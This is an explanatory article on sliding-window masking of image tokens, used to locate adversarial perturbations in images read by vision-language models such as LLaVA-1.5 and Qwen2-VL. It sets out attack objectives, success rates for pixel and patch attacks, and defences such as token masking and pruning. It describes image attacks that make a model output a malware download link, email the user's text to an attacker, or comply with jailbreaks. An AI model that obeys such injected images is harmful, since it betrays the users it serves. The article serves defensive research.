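# Sliding-window masking for locating adversarial effects in images read by vision-language models

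## How a vision-language model reads a picture and how a picture can attack it

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and text as input and produces text. Assistants built on these models describe photographs, answer questions about scanned forms and work from screenshots of web pages. The picture often comes from someone other than the user, and that person can tamper with it. In a visual prompt injection, the image steers the model's output in place of the user's text. An attacker can do this crudely by printing an instruction in the picture. A subtler method is an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that is optimised to make the model produce an output the attacker wants and is often too faint for a person to notice.

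Sliding-window masking is a way to find which parts of an adversarial image an attack depends on. A researcher blanks out a short run of the vectors that represent the image inside the model, rather than its pixels, and counts how often the attack still works. The researcher then moves the blank along and counts again.

### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a useful example because its design is simple and researchers who study these attacks often use the LLaVA family. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers); a projector, which converts those vectors into a form the language model can use; and the language model, Vicuna. They took the encoder, already trained, from CLIP, an earlier system that learned to match pictures with captions.

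A photograph enters as a square of 336 by 336 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) set out in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, and its first step is to cut the photograph into a grid of small squares. Each small square is an image patch. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives

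$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has P = 14, so N = (336 × 336) / 14² = 576, in a grid of 24 rows and 24 columns.

The encoder lists the 588 numbers in each patch (14 × 14 pixels, three colours) and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of 1,024 numbers. It then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The 576 resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, 24 in a vision transformer of this size. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, self-attention works across the whole image from the first layer on, so a patch of sky in one corner can affect the vector for a shoe in the opposite corner. After the last layer, vector number 300 still occupies the slot for row 13, column 12, but it also contains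 information from the rest of the image. The architecture doesn't determine how much of the vector still describes that one patch.

Next comes the projector. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, it was a single matrix W:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where Z_v stands for the encoder's vectors and H_v for the converted ones. LLaVA-1.5 has a small two-layer network in its place. The job is the same: each vector comes out at the length that the language model uses for words, which is 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026). The projector handles each vector separately, so 576 go in and 576 come out in the same order. These 576 outputs are the image tokens.

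The language model receives one long sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, as *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) comes first, then the image tokens, then the user's text. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next text token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. The language model has no other access to the pixels, so an adversarial image can affect the answer only through those 576 image vectors, which makes them an attractive place to look for the attack.

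The number of tokens per picture varies between models, and one token does not always correspond to one patch. InternVL3.5 divides a 448 by 448 pixel input into a 32 by 32 grid of patches, then merges each two-by-two block into one token, which leaves 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT cuts a large picture into several views and encodes each separately. In the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) used, one picture could produce 2,880 tokens. Tokens that are next to each other in the sequence may not be adjacent in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 orders its tokens row by row, so token 25 lies directly beneath token 1, while tokens 24 and 25 come from opposite edges.

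### What the attacker optimises

An attacker who works through text must choose from a fixed vocabulary. Images allow much finer control, because the attacker can change each pixel slightly and, given the model's weights, calculate how each change affects the output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, compared the two channels by replacing words in the prompt with synonyms and, separately, adding random noise to the image. The noise changed the model's output probabilities more. The comparison is only suggestive, because synonym swaps and noise can't be measured on the same scale, but it is consistent with how easily image attacks succeed on open models.

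The attacker's aim has a compact mathematical form. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, who also ran a sliding-window experiment on image tokens, start from the probability that the model writes a whole target text t₁, …, t_l when it has the prompt x and the image y:

$$P(t_{1:l} \mid x, y) = \prod_{i=1}^{l} P(t_i \mid x, t_{1:i-1}, y)$$

This is the probability of the first target token, times the probability of the second once the first is in place, and so on. The adversarial image is then

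$$y_{adv} = \underset{\|y' - y\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max} \; P(t_{1:l} \mid x, y')$$

The attack looks for the image y' that makes the target text most probable, among all images that differ from the original y by no more than ε. The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a target has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of only about 0.12; at 0.99 each, it rises to about 0.82. Modestly weakening the image's influence on each token of a long target can therefore make the attack fail.

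The formula does not reward an attack for being concentrated in one part of the image, for being spread out, or for surviving later damage, so experiments are needed to find out where a finished attack sits and how sturdy it is.

The condition under the "arg max" limits what the attacker may change, and two kinds of limit are common. The first lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. The size of the change is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. The second lets the attacker change only one small region, but in any way. For example, an attacker might control one advertisement on a web page that an assistant views as a screenshot. Researchers also call this region a patch, though it is usually far larger than the encoder's image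 patches.

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds on an early LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters. One attack was meant to make the model write a fixed sentence that sends the user to a malicious download. A harder one was meant to make it copy the user's text into a command that would email that text to the attacker. The table shows how often each succeeded.

| Limit on the change | Fixed sentence | Leaking the user's text |
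|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel, up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| Every pixel, up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Every pixel, up to 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| Square in a fixed place, 40 pixels wide | 0% | 0% |
| Square in a fixed place, 60 pixels wide | 95% | 4% |
| Square in a fixed place, 80 pixels wide | 100% | 79% |
| Square in a random place, 120 pixels wide | 0% | 0% |
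| Square in a random place, 160 pixels wide | 98% | 0% |

Doubling the per-pixel limit from 2/255 to 4/255 takes the fixed-sentence attack from never working to nearly always working. A square in a fixed place needs to cover about 7% of the picture, whereas one that must work anywhere needs about half. A researcher trying to locate an attack knows in advance which pixels a fixed square changed and can check the result against them, but has no such reference when the attack changes every pixel.

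A second distinction concerns the prompt. The formula above contains a single prompt x, and an image made that way has no reason to work when the user asks something else. Wang and colleagues made images of this prompt-specific kind, with 500 combinations of prompt, picture and target text, and reached an average success rate of 90.25% across four open models. A universal image has to work for many prompts at once, so its objective adds up the log-probabilities over a collection of K pairs of prompt and target:

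$$y_{adv} = \underset{\|y' - y\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t^k \mid x^k, y')$$

Bailey and colleagues' images were universal, and the fixed-sentence figures in the table come from testing them on 1,000 instructions that were not used to make the images. Universal images suit masking experiments well because one image can be tested with many prompts, which gives a success rate for every position of the mask. A prompt-specific image gives only a single yes or no at each position, so the researcher has to average over different images, whose weak points may lie in different places.

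To pursue either objective, the attacker must be able to compute with the model's internals, which in practice means the model's weights must be public. Bailey and colleagues also tested their images on a model they had not optimised against, and the success rate was 0%. Even an image they optimised on two models together, which worked on both, failed completely on a third.

### Counting successes

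The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the attacker achieves their goal. Researchers mostly use one of two judges to decide what counts as success.

The stricter judge is exact string match. Bailey and colleagues counted the fixed-sentence attack as a success only if the reply was identical to the target, ignoring spaces at either end. This rule requires no subjective judgment, but it treats a near miss the same as a total failure. For example, the text-based attack they used for comparison scored only 13.5%, yet most of the replies contained the target sentence followed by stray words. An ASR of zero under this rule may mean that the model has gone back to answering the user, or that it still writes the attacker's sentence with a small error.

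The other judge is a second language model, which is given the reply and a description of the attacker's goal and judges whether the reply meets that goal. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for attacks whose goals allow many wordings. Such a judge can accept a paraphrase, but it makes some errors. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, compared an automatic similarity score with human judgments on 300 samples and found that the two agreed on 93.7% of them.

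With looser goals, the ASR may also be above zero before any perturbation. Wang and colleagues found that unperturbed LLaVA complied with a standard set of harmful requests 42.77% of the time, compared with 1.73% for Qwen2-VL. A fall to 40% would therefore bring LLaVA back to about its unperturbed rate but leave Qwen2-VL far above its own.

In 2026, the success of pixel attacks on commercial models depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy changed pixels by at most 16/255 and made GPT-5 describe a different picture in 97% of trials, Gemini-3.5-Flash in 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, but their test was lenient and accepted a similarity score of 0.3 out of 1. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) required a specified harmful output. Perturbations built on other models produced it in only 0–10% of cases on Claude-Opus-4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro,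 while the paper's own attack, which used visible text in the image, succeeded in at least 47%.

### Covering part of a picture

The idea of hiding parts of an image to find out what a model relies on is older than vision-language models. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier located the object it named or only used the surroundings. They moved a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position.

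One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the classifier's top answer remained "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that label dropped sharply, and if the ball was still in view the top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel, but the most active feature detector in the network's last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, so looking at what was active inside the network would have pointed to the wrong part.

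This is occlusion attribution: scoring a part of the input by how much the output changes when that part is covered. If s(y) is the model's score for the intact image and s(y₋ᵤ) the score with the square at position u, the attribution of that position is

$$A(u) = s(y) - s(y_{-u})$$

and the values for all positions together make a heat map. The same subtraction works on an attacked image. The score becomes the attack success rate in place of the probability of a correct label, and the cover can go over image tokens as easily as over pixels.

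The researcher must choose what fills the covered area. Zeiler and Fergus used plain grey. Zhou and colleagues used random pixel values in a 2014 variant described in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit for an output among parts of the input, lists other common reference values, including all zeros, the average input and a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. An occlusion score compares the model's behaviour with the original content to its behaviour with one particular substitute, so a different substitute can give a different score.

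## The sliding-window test and how to read its curves

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead slid a run of zeros along the list of image tokens in *Localization then Neutralization*, a version of their *Localize and Neutralize* paper. They tested adversarial images that already worked to find which tokens the attack depended on. They concluded that it depends on only a few, and based a defence, Gradient Token Masking, on that result.

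### The procedure

Let e₁, …, eₙ be the n image tokens of an adversarial image. The test has these steps:

1. Run the image through the encoder and projector once, and store the n tokens.
2. Choose a window width w, and set the start index j to 1.
3. Replace tokens j to j+w−1 with zero vectors. Leave all the others as they are.
4. Give the masked sequence to the language model together with a test prompt, and let it write a reply. Do this for every test prompt.
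5. Record the share of replies that meet the attacker's goal.
6. Move the window along by one token and repeat, until j reaches n.
7. Start again with a different w.

With K test prompts, and with S_k(j) equal to 1 if the attack works on prompt k and 0 if it fails, each point on the curve is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_w(j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k(j)$$

The test masks image tokens after the encoder has produced them, so no pixels change. Covering an image patch with grey would give the encoder a different picture, and self-attention could then change every image token. Zeroing token 300 leaves the other tokens unchanged, so the researcher knows exactly what changed in the language model's input. It is harder to tell what that change means for the picture, because the other tokens still contain anything the encoder copied into them from patch 300.

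Zeroing a token also leaves it in the sequence, so the other tokens keep their positions and the language model still processes a vector in the masked slot.

The curve needs careful reading at both ends. Zhang and colleagues let j run to n, so the last few windows extend past the final token and presumably mask fewer than w tokens. Tokens near the start fall inside fewer windows. With w = 16, token 1 falls inside only the window that starts at j = 1, token 2 falls inside two windows, and every token from 16 onwards falls inside sixteen. A token that the attack needs will therefore leave a narrower mark on the curve if it is near the start. Letting the first windows begin before token 1 would fix this.

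### Three curves from one model

Zhang and colleagues published curves for three attacks on Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. Two use the fixed-sentence attack of Bailey and colleagues. The third uses a jailbreak image, which is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

| Attack | Limit on the change | How success is judged | ASR with no mask |
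|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Every pixel, up to 32/255 | Exact string match | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | One square, 100 pixels wide | Exact string match | 100% |
| Jailbreak | Every pixel, up to 64/255 | GPT-4o-mini | 68.18% |

The last column gives the unmasked rates, which come from the paper's main results for attacks under the same limits. The flat part of a curve is informative only when compared with these rates. If the jailbreak curve were flat at 40%, for example, and the unmasked rate were much higher, then every mask would be weakening the attack by about the same amount, wherever it fell.

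Zhang and colleagues report that ASR barely changes at most window positions but drops when the window covers "certain specific narrow intervals". They call this a "plateau and valley pattern", where the plateaus are the flat stretches of the curve and the valleys are the narrow dips.

The paper's text and captions describe the shape of the curves but do not give the window widths, the start indices of the valleys, the ASR at the bottom of each valley, or the number of image tokens, which for Qwen2-VL depends on the image size. The wording also leaves it unclear how far ASR falls. One sentence describes "a significant decline" in ASR, and the next paragraph describes "a complete collapse of adversarial efficacy" when the critical tokens are masked. A fall from 100% to 60% would fit the first description but not the second.

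So the written account supports the claim that the curves are uneven, with narrow low stretches, but not a figure such as "ten tokens out of several hundred". In a summary for general readers on the ICML 2026 conference site, Zhang and colleagues write that the attacks "usually do not depend on the whole image". "Usually" is a strong claim to base on three curves from one model, although the paper's defence results also provide evidence from two more models.

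Each caption refers to a single adversarial image, which is a limitation because two images made by the same recipe can behave very differently. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) made their own fixed-sentence images for Qwen2-VL in *AVERT*, a paper on a rival defence. Their attack with an 80-pixel square worked on every question. Their attack with a larger, 100-pixel square worked on only 16.4%, whereas Zhang and colleagues' corresponding attack worked every time. If two runs under the same limit can differ that much in whether the attack works, they may also differ in which tokens it uses. Testing several images per setting would show whether valleys are a regular feature of these attacks and whether they tend to fall in the same places.

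### What the width of a valley shows

A valley is nearly always wider or narrower than the group of tokens that causes it, because the horizontal axis shows only where the window starts, and the window spans multiple tokens. For example, the window covers a single critical token at position a whenever its start position j is between a−w+1 and a, so that one token produces a valley w positions wide. With w = 32, the token could easily be mistaken for a group of 32.

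If the attack uses a run of s adjacent tokens, at positions a to a+s−1, the curve's shape depends on how much of the run a mask must cover before the attack fails.

If masking any one of them is enough, the attack fails whenever the window touches the run. The earliest such window ends on the run's first token, so it starts at a−w+1. The latest starts on the run's last token, a+s−1. Counting the positions from one to the other gives a valley of width

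$$V_{\text{any}} = w + s - 1$$

If the attack survives until all s tokens are masked, the window has to contain the whole run. The earliest window that does so ends on the run's last token and starts at a+s−w, and the latest starts at a. The width is then

$$V_{\text{all}} = w - s + 1$$

and if w is smaller than s there is no valley, since no window is long enough to cover the run.

There are cases in between. An attack might tolerate the loss of one or two tokens from its run and fail when it loses m of them. The same counting gives

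$$V_m = w + s - 2m + 1 \qquad (w \ge m)$$

which turns into the first formula when m = 1 and the second when m = s. Here is how wide the valley would be for a run of five tokens, with a single critical token for comparison.

| What breaks the attack | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one particular token | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Masking any one of five adjacent tokens | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Masking at least three of the five | no valley | 4 | 8 |
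| Masking all five | no valley | no valley | 4 |

On a perfectly clean curve, one width would be enough to separate "any one of five" from "all five". At w = 8, the first gives a valley wider than the window, and the second gives a narrower one. On a real curve the edges of a valley are ragged, so telling 12 positions from 8 could be difficult. Adding w = 2 makes the two cases much easier to separate, because the researcher only has to tell a valley from no valley.

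A single critical token and a run of five that fails when it loses three both give valleys of 4 positions at w = 4 and 8 positions at w = 8. They differ only at w = 2, where the single token produces a valley and the run does not. In general, the smallest width that produces a valley equals m, the number of tokens the run must lose to fail. The difference V−w is the same at every width that produces a valley, so the run's length s is (V−w) + 2m − 1. Testing several widths, as Zhang and colleagues did, therefore makes it possible to work out how many tokens the attack uses in that stretch and how many it can lose without failing.

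All of this assumes that the critical tokens are adjacent. Suppose two critical tokens are ten places apart, and masking either one breaks the attack. With w = 4, the curve has two valleys of four positions each, with six unaffected positions between them. With w = 16, the two valleys merge into one that is 26 positions wide, and the formula for V_any would wrongly give a run of 11 critical tokens. Narrow windows are better at separating critical tokens. Wide windows can find a group that no narrow window covers, but they also remove more of the image. A window of 64 tokens would mask a ninth of a LLaVA-1.5 image, and a fall in ASR after that much damage is weak evidence about any particular token.

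### What the depth of a valley shows

Each point on the curve is an average over prompts, so a partial dip is ambiguous. An ASR of 50% could mean that the mask always breaks the attack for half of the prompts and never for the other half. If the model samples its output, it could also mean that the attack succeeds about half the time on every prompt.

Averaging can also distort the width. For example, with w = 8, half of the prompts might depend on token 101 and the other half on token 109. The first group fails for start positions 94 to 101 and the second for 102 to 109, so the averaged curve has one valley, 16 positions wide, at 50%. Applying the formula for V_any to this valley suggests nine adjacent tokens of moderate importance, but there are only two tokens, each decisive for half of the prompts.

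The remedy needs no new experiments, since the existing one has already produced the individual successes and failures. Plotting them as a grid, with one row per prompt and one column per start position, would show the two groups. A universal image is the same for every prompt, so column 101 refers to the same part of the image in every row.

### How much of a dip could be chance

Zhang and colleagues do not state how many prompts went into the curves. Most of the percentages in their main tables are multiples of 1/110. For example, 0.91% is one success in 110, 2.73% is three, and 68.18% is 75. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the attacks of Bailey and colleagues on the newer Qwen3-VL, report using 110 questions for each limit on the perturbation. The standard test set here therefore probably has 110 prompts. The curves may or may not use all of them, and using fewer would make sense given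 how many positions each curve has.

If K prompts are a random sample of what users might ask, and the true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

With 110 prompts, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points at p = 50% and 4.4 points at the jailbreak image's unmasked rate of 68%. With only 20 prompts, it would be 11 points at 50%. The error is much smaller near 100%. If the attack works on all 110 prompts, the true failure rate is probably below 3%. The two fixed-sentence curves start near 100%, so their baselines are much less noisy than the jailbreak curve's, and a ten-point dip on them is stronger evidence of a real effect.

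A comparison between a masked and an unmasked run is usually more precise than this formula suggests, because the prompts are the same in both. What counts is how many prompts change sides. Let b be the number that go from success to failure under the mask, and c the number that go the other way. The change in ASR is (b−c)/K, and its standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{K}\,}$$

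For example, if 12 of 110 jailbreak prompts stop working and 6 start working, ASR falls by 5.5 points with a standard error of 3.8, which is weak evidence of a real change. A fixed-sentence attack that starts at 100% has no failures that could become successes, so c is zero.

A curve with 576 positions also has 576 chances to produce a low point by luck. If a researcher drew fresh prompts at every position and the mask had no effect anywhere, the lowest point on a curve with a true level of 68% would typically be about 14 points too low. The error should be smaller on real curves, because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens and all positions share their prompts. But the lowest point of a valley still tends to overstate its depth, because the researcher picked it for being low. A simple safeguard is to find the valley with half of the prompts and measure its depth with the other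 half.

The formulas for valley width provide another check. If masking one token breaks the attack, the valley must be at least w positions wide, except at the very start of the sequence. A lone low point on a curve made with w = 16 can't come from a single critical token, because neighboring windows would cover that token too. It could come from a run of 16 tokens that must all be masked together, but otherwise it is probably noise.

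### What exact matching hides

In the two fixed-sentence curves, the reply has to reproduce this sentence:

> Download the guide at malware.com for an interactive tour!

Exact string matching counts a near miss as a failure, so a small change in the output can produce a valley. If masking a window led the model to end the sentence with a full stop for every prompt, ASR would drop from 100% to zero, even though the user would still get the malicious link.

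Nguyen and colleagues score the same attack a little more loosely, counting a reply as a success if it begins with the target. This allows extra text after the target but not a wrong character inside it. For a different family of attacks, from Wang and colleagues, they accept a reply that reproduces at least 80% of the target's words in order, ignoring case and punctuation. For the nine-word sentence above, the 80% rule would ignore the full stop and allow one wrong word, even if that word were the web address and the error made the attack useless to the attacker. No rule is perfect, so a researcher who wants to know what a valley consists of should read some of the replies at its lowest point.

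Any yes-or-no rule turns gradual changes into jumps. A model that always writes its most probable next token produces the target as long as each target token is more probable than every alternative. Suppose one target token has a probability of 0.99 without a mask. One window lowers it to 0.60, but the reply doesn't change, so the attack still counts as a success. Another window lowers it to 0.45 while a different token rises to 0.50, and the attack fails. The two windows did similar damage, but one appears on the curve's plateau and the other at the bottom of a valley.

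A plateau and a valley in the curve do not prove that only a few tokens matter. The tokens under the plateau may all contribute to the attack, but too little for masking one window of them to stop it, and the tokens under the valley may contribute only slightly more than their neighbours.

A graded score would show the difference. The logarithm of the target's probability, which the attacker set out to maximise, is a sum over the target's tokens:

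$$\log P(t_{1:l} \mid x, \tilde{E}^{(j)}) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \log P(t_i \mid x, t_{1:i-1}, \tilde{E}^{(j)})$$

Here Ẽ⁽ʲ⁾ is the token sequence with the window at j masked. Subtracting its value from the value for the unmasked sequence measures damage without a threshold. In the example above, the first window scores 0.50 and the second 0.79. Plotted against j, these scores would look like a gentle slope.

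Each term of the sum is also useful separately, because it gives the probability of one target token given all the earlier ones. A mask might make "Download" very unlikely as the first word but barely affect the rest, since the words after "for an interactive" can mostly be predicted from the text so far. In that case, the masked tokens were needed to start the attack but not to continue it. ASR alone could not distinguish this mask from one that makes every word less likely.

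Nguyen and colleagues use a score of this type in their defence, but with a different intervention. They remove certain unusual directions from the vectors that the language model's attention layers read from the image, then measure how far the log-probability of the model's own answer falls. They average over only the three answer tokens that fall furthest, so that unaffected words in a long answer don't dilute the result. For one attacked image, which forced a caption about zebras, the score was 5.91, meaning those three tokens became about 370 times less probable on average. The intervention also lowers the probability of honest answers, and they had to set a threshold for each model, ranging from 1.25 for LLaVA to 3.59 for Qwen2-VL. A graded masking curve would need the same kind of reference, obtained by applying the same windows to a clean image and scoring the model's ordinary answer.

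Scoring the model's own answer also makes the test usable on jailbreaks. A jailbreak can succeed with any of a huge number of harmful replies, so there is no single target whose probability one could track, but one can track the probability of the reply the model gave before masking. The attack may still work after a large fall in that probability, so the graded score can't replace ASR, and a researcher would want to plot both.

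### The cost of a curve

The full test is slow. Take LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens as an example, with 110 prompts at each position. One window width requires

$$576 \times 110 = 63{,}360$$

generated replies. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 3.28 seconds per reply for an undefended model. At that speed, one width takes about 58 hours if the replies come one at a time, and three widths take a week. Nguyen and colleagues measured 2.00 seconds per input for Qwen2-VL on a single graphics card, which would bring one width down to 35 hours. Processing many prompts together would shorten this further. A high-resolution picture with 2,880 tokens would make it five times longer.

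The encoder has to run only once per image because the masks are applied after it, whereas a test that covered pixels would have to encode the image again for every position. The window can also move more than one token at a time. If w = 16 and the window moves 16 tokens at each step, there are 36 positions and 3,960 replies, which take less than four hours at the slower speed. Every token is still masked once, so the test catches any token that is critical by itself, but it can miss a run of tokens that must be masked together if the run straddles the boundary between two windows. Moving the window by 8 tokens doubles the work and guarantees that some window completely covers any run of up to nine tokens. The researcher can then retest the low stretches of the curve with narrow windows and single-token steps.

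The log-probability score also takes less compute at each position, because the model can process all the tokens of an already written target in one pass instead of generating a reply one token at a time. It gives more information per prompt than a single yes or no, so fewer prompts may be enough to draw a usable curve.

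## The view that a few image tokens carry the attack

Zhang and colleagues draw two conclusions from their plateaus and valleys. The first is that adversarial behaviour is "concentrated in a sparse subset of tokens" and that masking this subset stops the attack, which makes those tokens necessary. The second is that the image tokens contain "a sparse, independent substructure capable of maintaining full performance", which would make a few tokens sufficient. They have good evidence that a small set is necessary, but almost none that it is sufficient.

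### Zeroing 5% of the tokens

The best evidence comes from their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), rather than from the curves. For each image and prompt, GTM uses gradients to score how strongly each image token influences the model just before it starts its reply. It zeroes the top 5%, about 29 of the 576 tokens in a LLaVA-1.5 image, before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues chose 5% because masking more lowered ASR only slightly further and somewhat reduced the model's ordinary ability. The 5% figure is therefore a practical setting, and an attack may depend on fewer tokens.

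| Attack | ASR with no defence | ASR with 5% of tokens zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| VMA on Qwen2-VL, average of five goals | 90.54% | 0% |
| VMA on Phi-3-Vision, average of five goals | 99.09% | 1.64% |
| VMA on LLaVA-1.5, average of five goals | 99.64% | 1.27% |
| Fixed sentence, every pixel up to 32/255 | 100% | 0.91% |
| Fixed sentence, every pixel up to 64/255 | 100% | 5.45% |
| Fixed sentence, square in a fixed place, 100 pixels wide | 100% | 0% |
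| Fixed sentence, moving square, 320 pixels wide | 48.18% | 13.64% |
| Leaking the user's text, moving square, 400 pixels wide | 41.82% | 1.82% |
| Jailbreak image, every pixel up to 32/255 | 82.73% | 0.91% |
| BAP (jailbreak through image and prompt) | 30.91% | 20.91% |
| UMK (jailbreak through image and prompt) | 98.18% | 24.55% |
| JPS (jailbreak through image and prompt) | 99.09% | 10.00% |

VMA, the attack from *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, is prompt-specific. Its five goals include making the model refuse a harmless question and making it describe a scene that isn't in the picture.

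The effects are large and hold on three models. GPT-4o-mini judged the VMA replies, so a stray full stop can't explain the fall as it might under exact string match. The model also goes back to answering the user in the sample replies that Zhang and colleagues print. When the user asked for an antonym of "happy", the attacked model wrote a command to email the user's query. With 5% of the tokens zeroed, it answered "Sad." The result also doesn't depend on one way of making the image. GTM cut ASR from 80–97% to 1–6% on jailbreak images from two other optimisers, APGD and MI-FGSM.

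No attack in the table takes GTM into account, and attacks that do so succeed more often. Of the table's image-only attacks, the 320-pixel moving square, which has to work wherever it lands in the picture, did best against GTM. About 28% of its successes survived, compared with less than 6% for the table's attacks that change every pixel. An attack optimised to work from many positions may spread its effect over more tokens than a 5% budget covers. GTM may also have picked the wrong tokens. But the leaking attack with a moving square lost nearly all of its successes, so moving squares don't consistently survive GTM.

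About two-thirds of BAP's successes survived GTM, but BAP also works through the prompt, which GTM doesn't change. GTM left BAP at 20.91%, and the other four defences in the same comparison left it at 22.73% or higher. Running BAP's prompts with an unaltered image would show how much of that 20.91% comes from the text alone. Until someone does that, BAP is weak evidence either way about image tokens. Zhang and colleagues also used a larger set of harmful requests, on which ASR fell from 97.69% to 20.19% for JPS and from 71.54% to 7.88% for UltraBreak, another recent jailbreak.

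Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison with 5% of the tokens chosen at random. If zeroing 29 random tokens also stopped the attack, the high-scoring tokens would be no more important than the others. The plateaus make this less likely for the three images behind the curves, because zeroing a window in most places had little effect. But a window covers neighbouring tokens, and zeroing 29 scattered tokens could have more or less effect than zeroing a block of the same size.

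GTM also scores the tokens afresh for every prompt. A universal image could therefore lose one set of 29 tokens when the user asks about multiplication and a different set when the user asks for an antonym, and ASR would fall to zero in both cases. If the sets mostly overlapped across prompts, it would be fair to say that particular image tokens carry the attack. Otherwise, the result would support only the weaker claim that every prompt has some small set of tokens without which the attack fails.

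### Pictures with visible harmful content

Similar claims about sparsity come from research on a different type of jailbreak, in which the harmful content is visible. In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two collections of such pictures, neither of which contains adversarial perturbations. FigStep has 500 pictures of harmful instructions written out as text. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 picture-question pairs, with pictures that are computer-generated scenes, printed words or both. Chen and colleagues conclude that less than 1% of tokens are responsible for the unsafe behaviour.

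They removed the hidden states (the vectors inside the language model) of whichever input carried the attack, image or text, in two to four consecutive layers. This cut ASR from 67.3% to 4.2%. In LLaVA-1.5, the vulnerable layers were 7 and 8. However, the intervention removed the whole image or the whole text in those layers, so it can't show that only a few tokens matter.

The figure of less than 1% comes from a separate measurement that removed nothing. Chen and colleagues compared each token's vector v with the vector r of an instruction to answer safely, and flagged the token as harmful if the distance between them exceeded a threshold α:

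$$1 - \cos(v, r) > \alpha$$

This flagged between 0.56% and 1.66% of tokens, depending on the model and the collection. The share depends on α, since a higher threshold flags fewer tokens. A token can also be far from a safety instruction without having any effect. In one violent scene, the flagged tokens covered armed figures and smoke, but also terrain and parts of the background.

The defence itself is a better test. It ranks tokens by the same distance and prunes the furthest ones in the vulnerable layers. The standard setting prunes 10%, and Chen and colleagues also tried other shares on LLaVA-1.5:

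| Share of tokens pruned | ASR on FigStep | ASR on MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

For LLaVA-1.5, the threshold flagged about 0.6% of tokens. Pruning the top 2.5% should remove all of those on a typical picture, plus three times as many others, but most of the attacks still worked. The flagged tokens therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Attack success collapses between 2.5% and 5% pruning, which is near GTM's budget, although the attacks, scores and layers all differ.

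The defence also prunes the user's text by the same method, so pruning image tokens may not explain all of its effect. In its equations, the safety instruction passes through the same layers as the user's input, which might by itself make the model more careful. The instruction could explain some of the fall at 2.5%, but not the much larger fall between 2.5% and 5%, because it is present at both levels.

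Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, likewise start from the idea that safety-critical information often sits in a small subset of image tokens. Their method adds something to those tokens instead of removing them. It takes the language model's vectors for nine risk words, such as "violence", "weapons" and "fraud", and looks for image tokens that resemble them. Each matching token h becomes

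$$h' = h + \sum_{k} s_k \, \frac{u_k}{\|u_k\|}$$

where u_k is the vector for risk word k, s_k is its cosine similarity to the token, and the sum includes only the words whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The purpose is to help the model recognise harmful content in a picture as readily as it would in text. On Qwen2-VL, changing 0.5–1% of the image tokens was enough for an effective defence. In the full evaluation on MM-SafetyBench, the model's average ASR fell from 49.38% to 4.71%.

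These tokens are not critical in the sense used in the masking experiments. In successful jailbreaks, the image tokens resembled the risk words less than in failed ones. The method therefore finds places where a warning can be strengthened, and an attack need not depend on those places. Because the method does not remove or isolate tokens, it does not test whether they are necessary or sufficient for an attack. Adding the same vectors to randomly chosen tokens would at least show whether the location matters. It might not matter much, since the experiments also used a system prompt that listed unsafe topics and instructed the model to refuse them.

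### Why necessary tokens may not be sufficient

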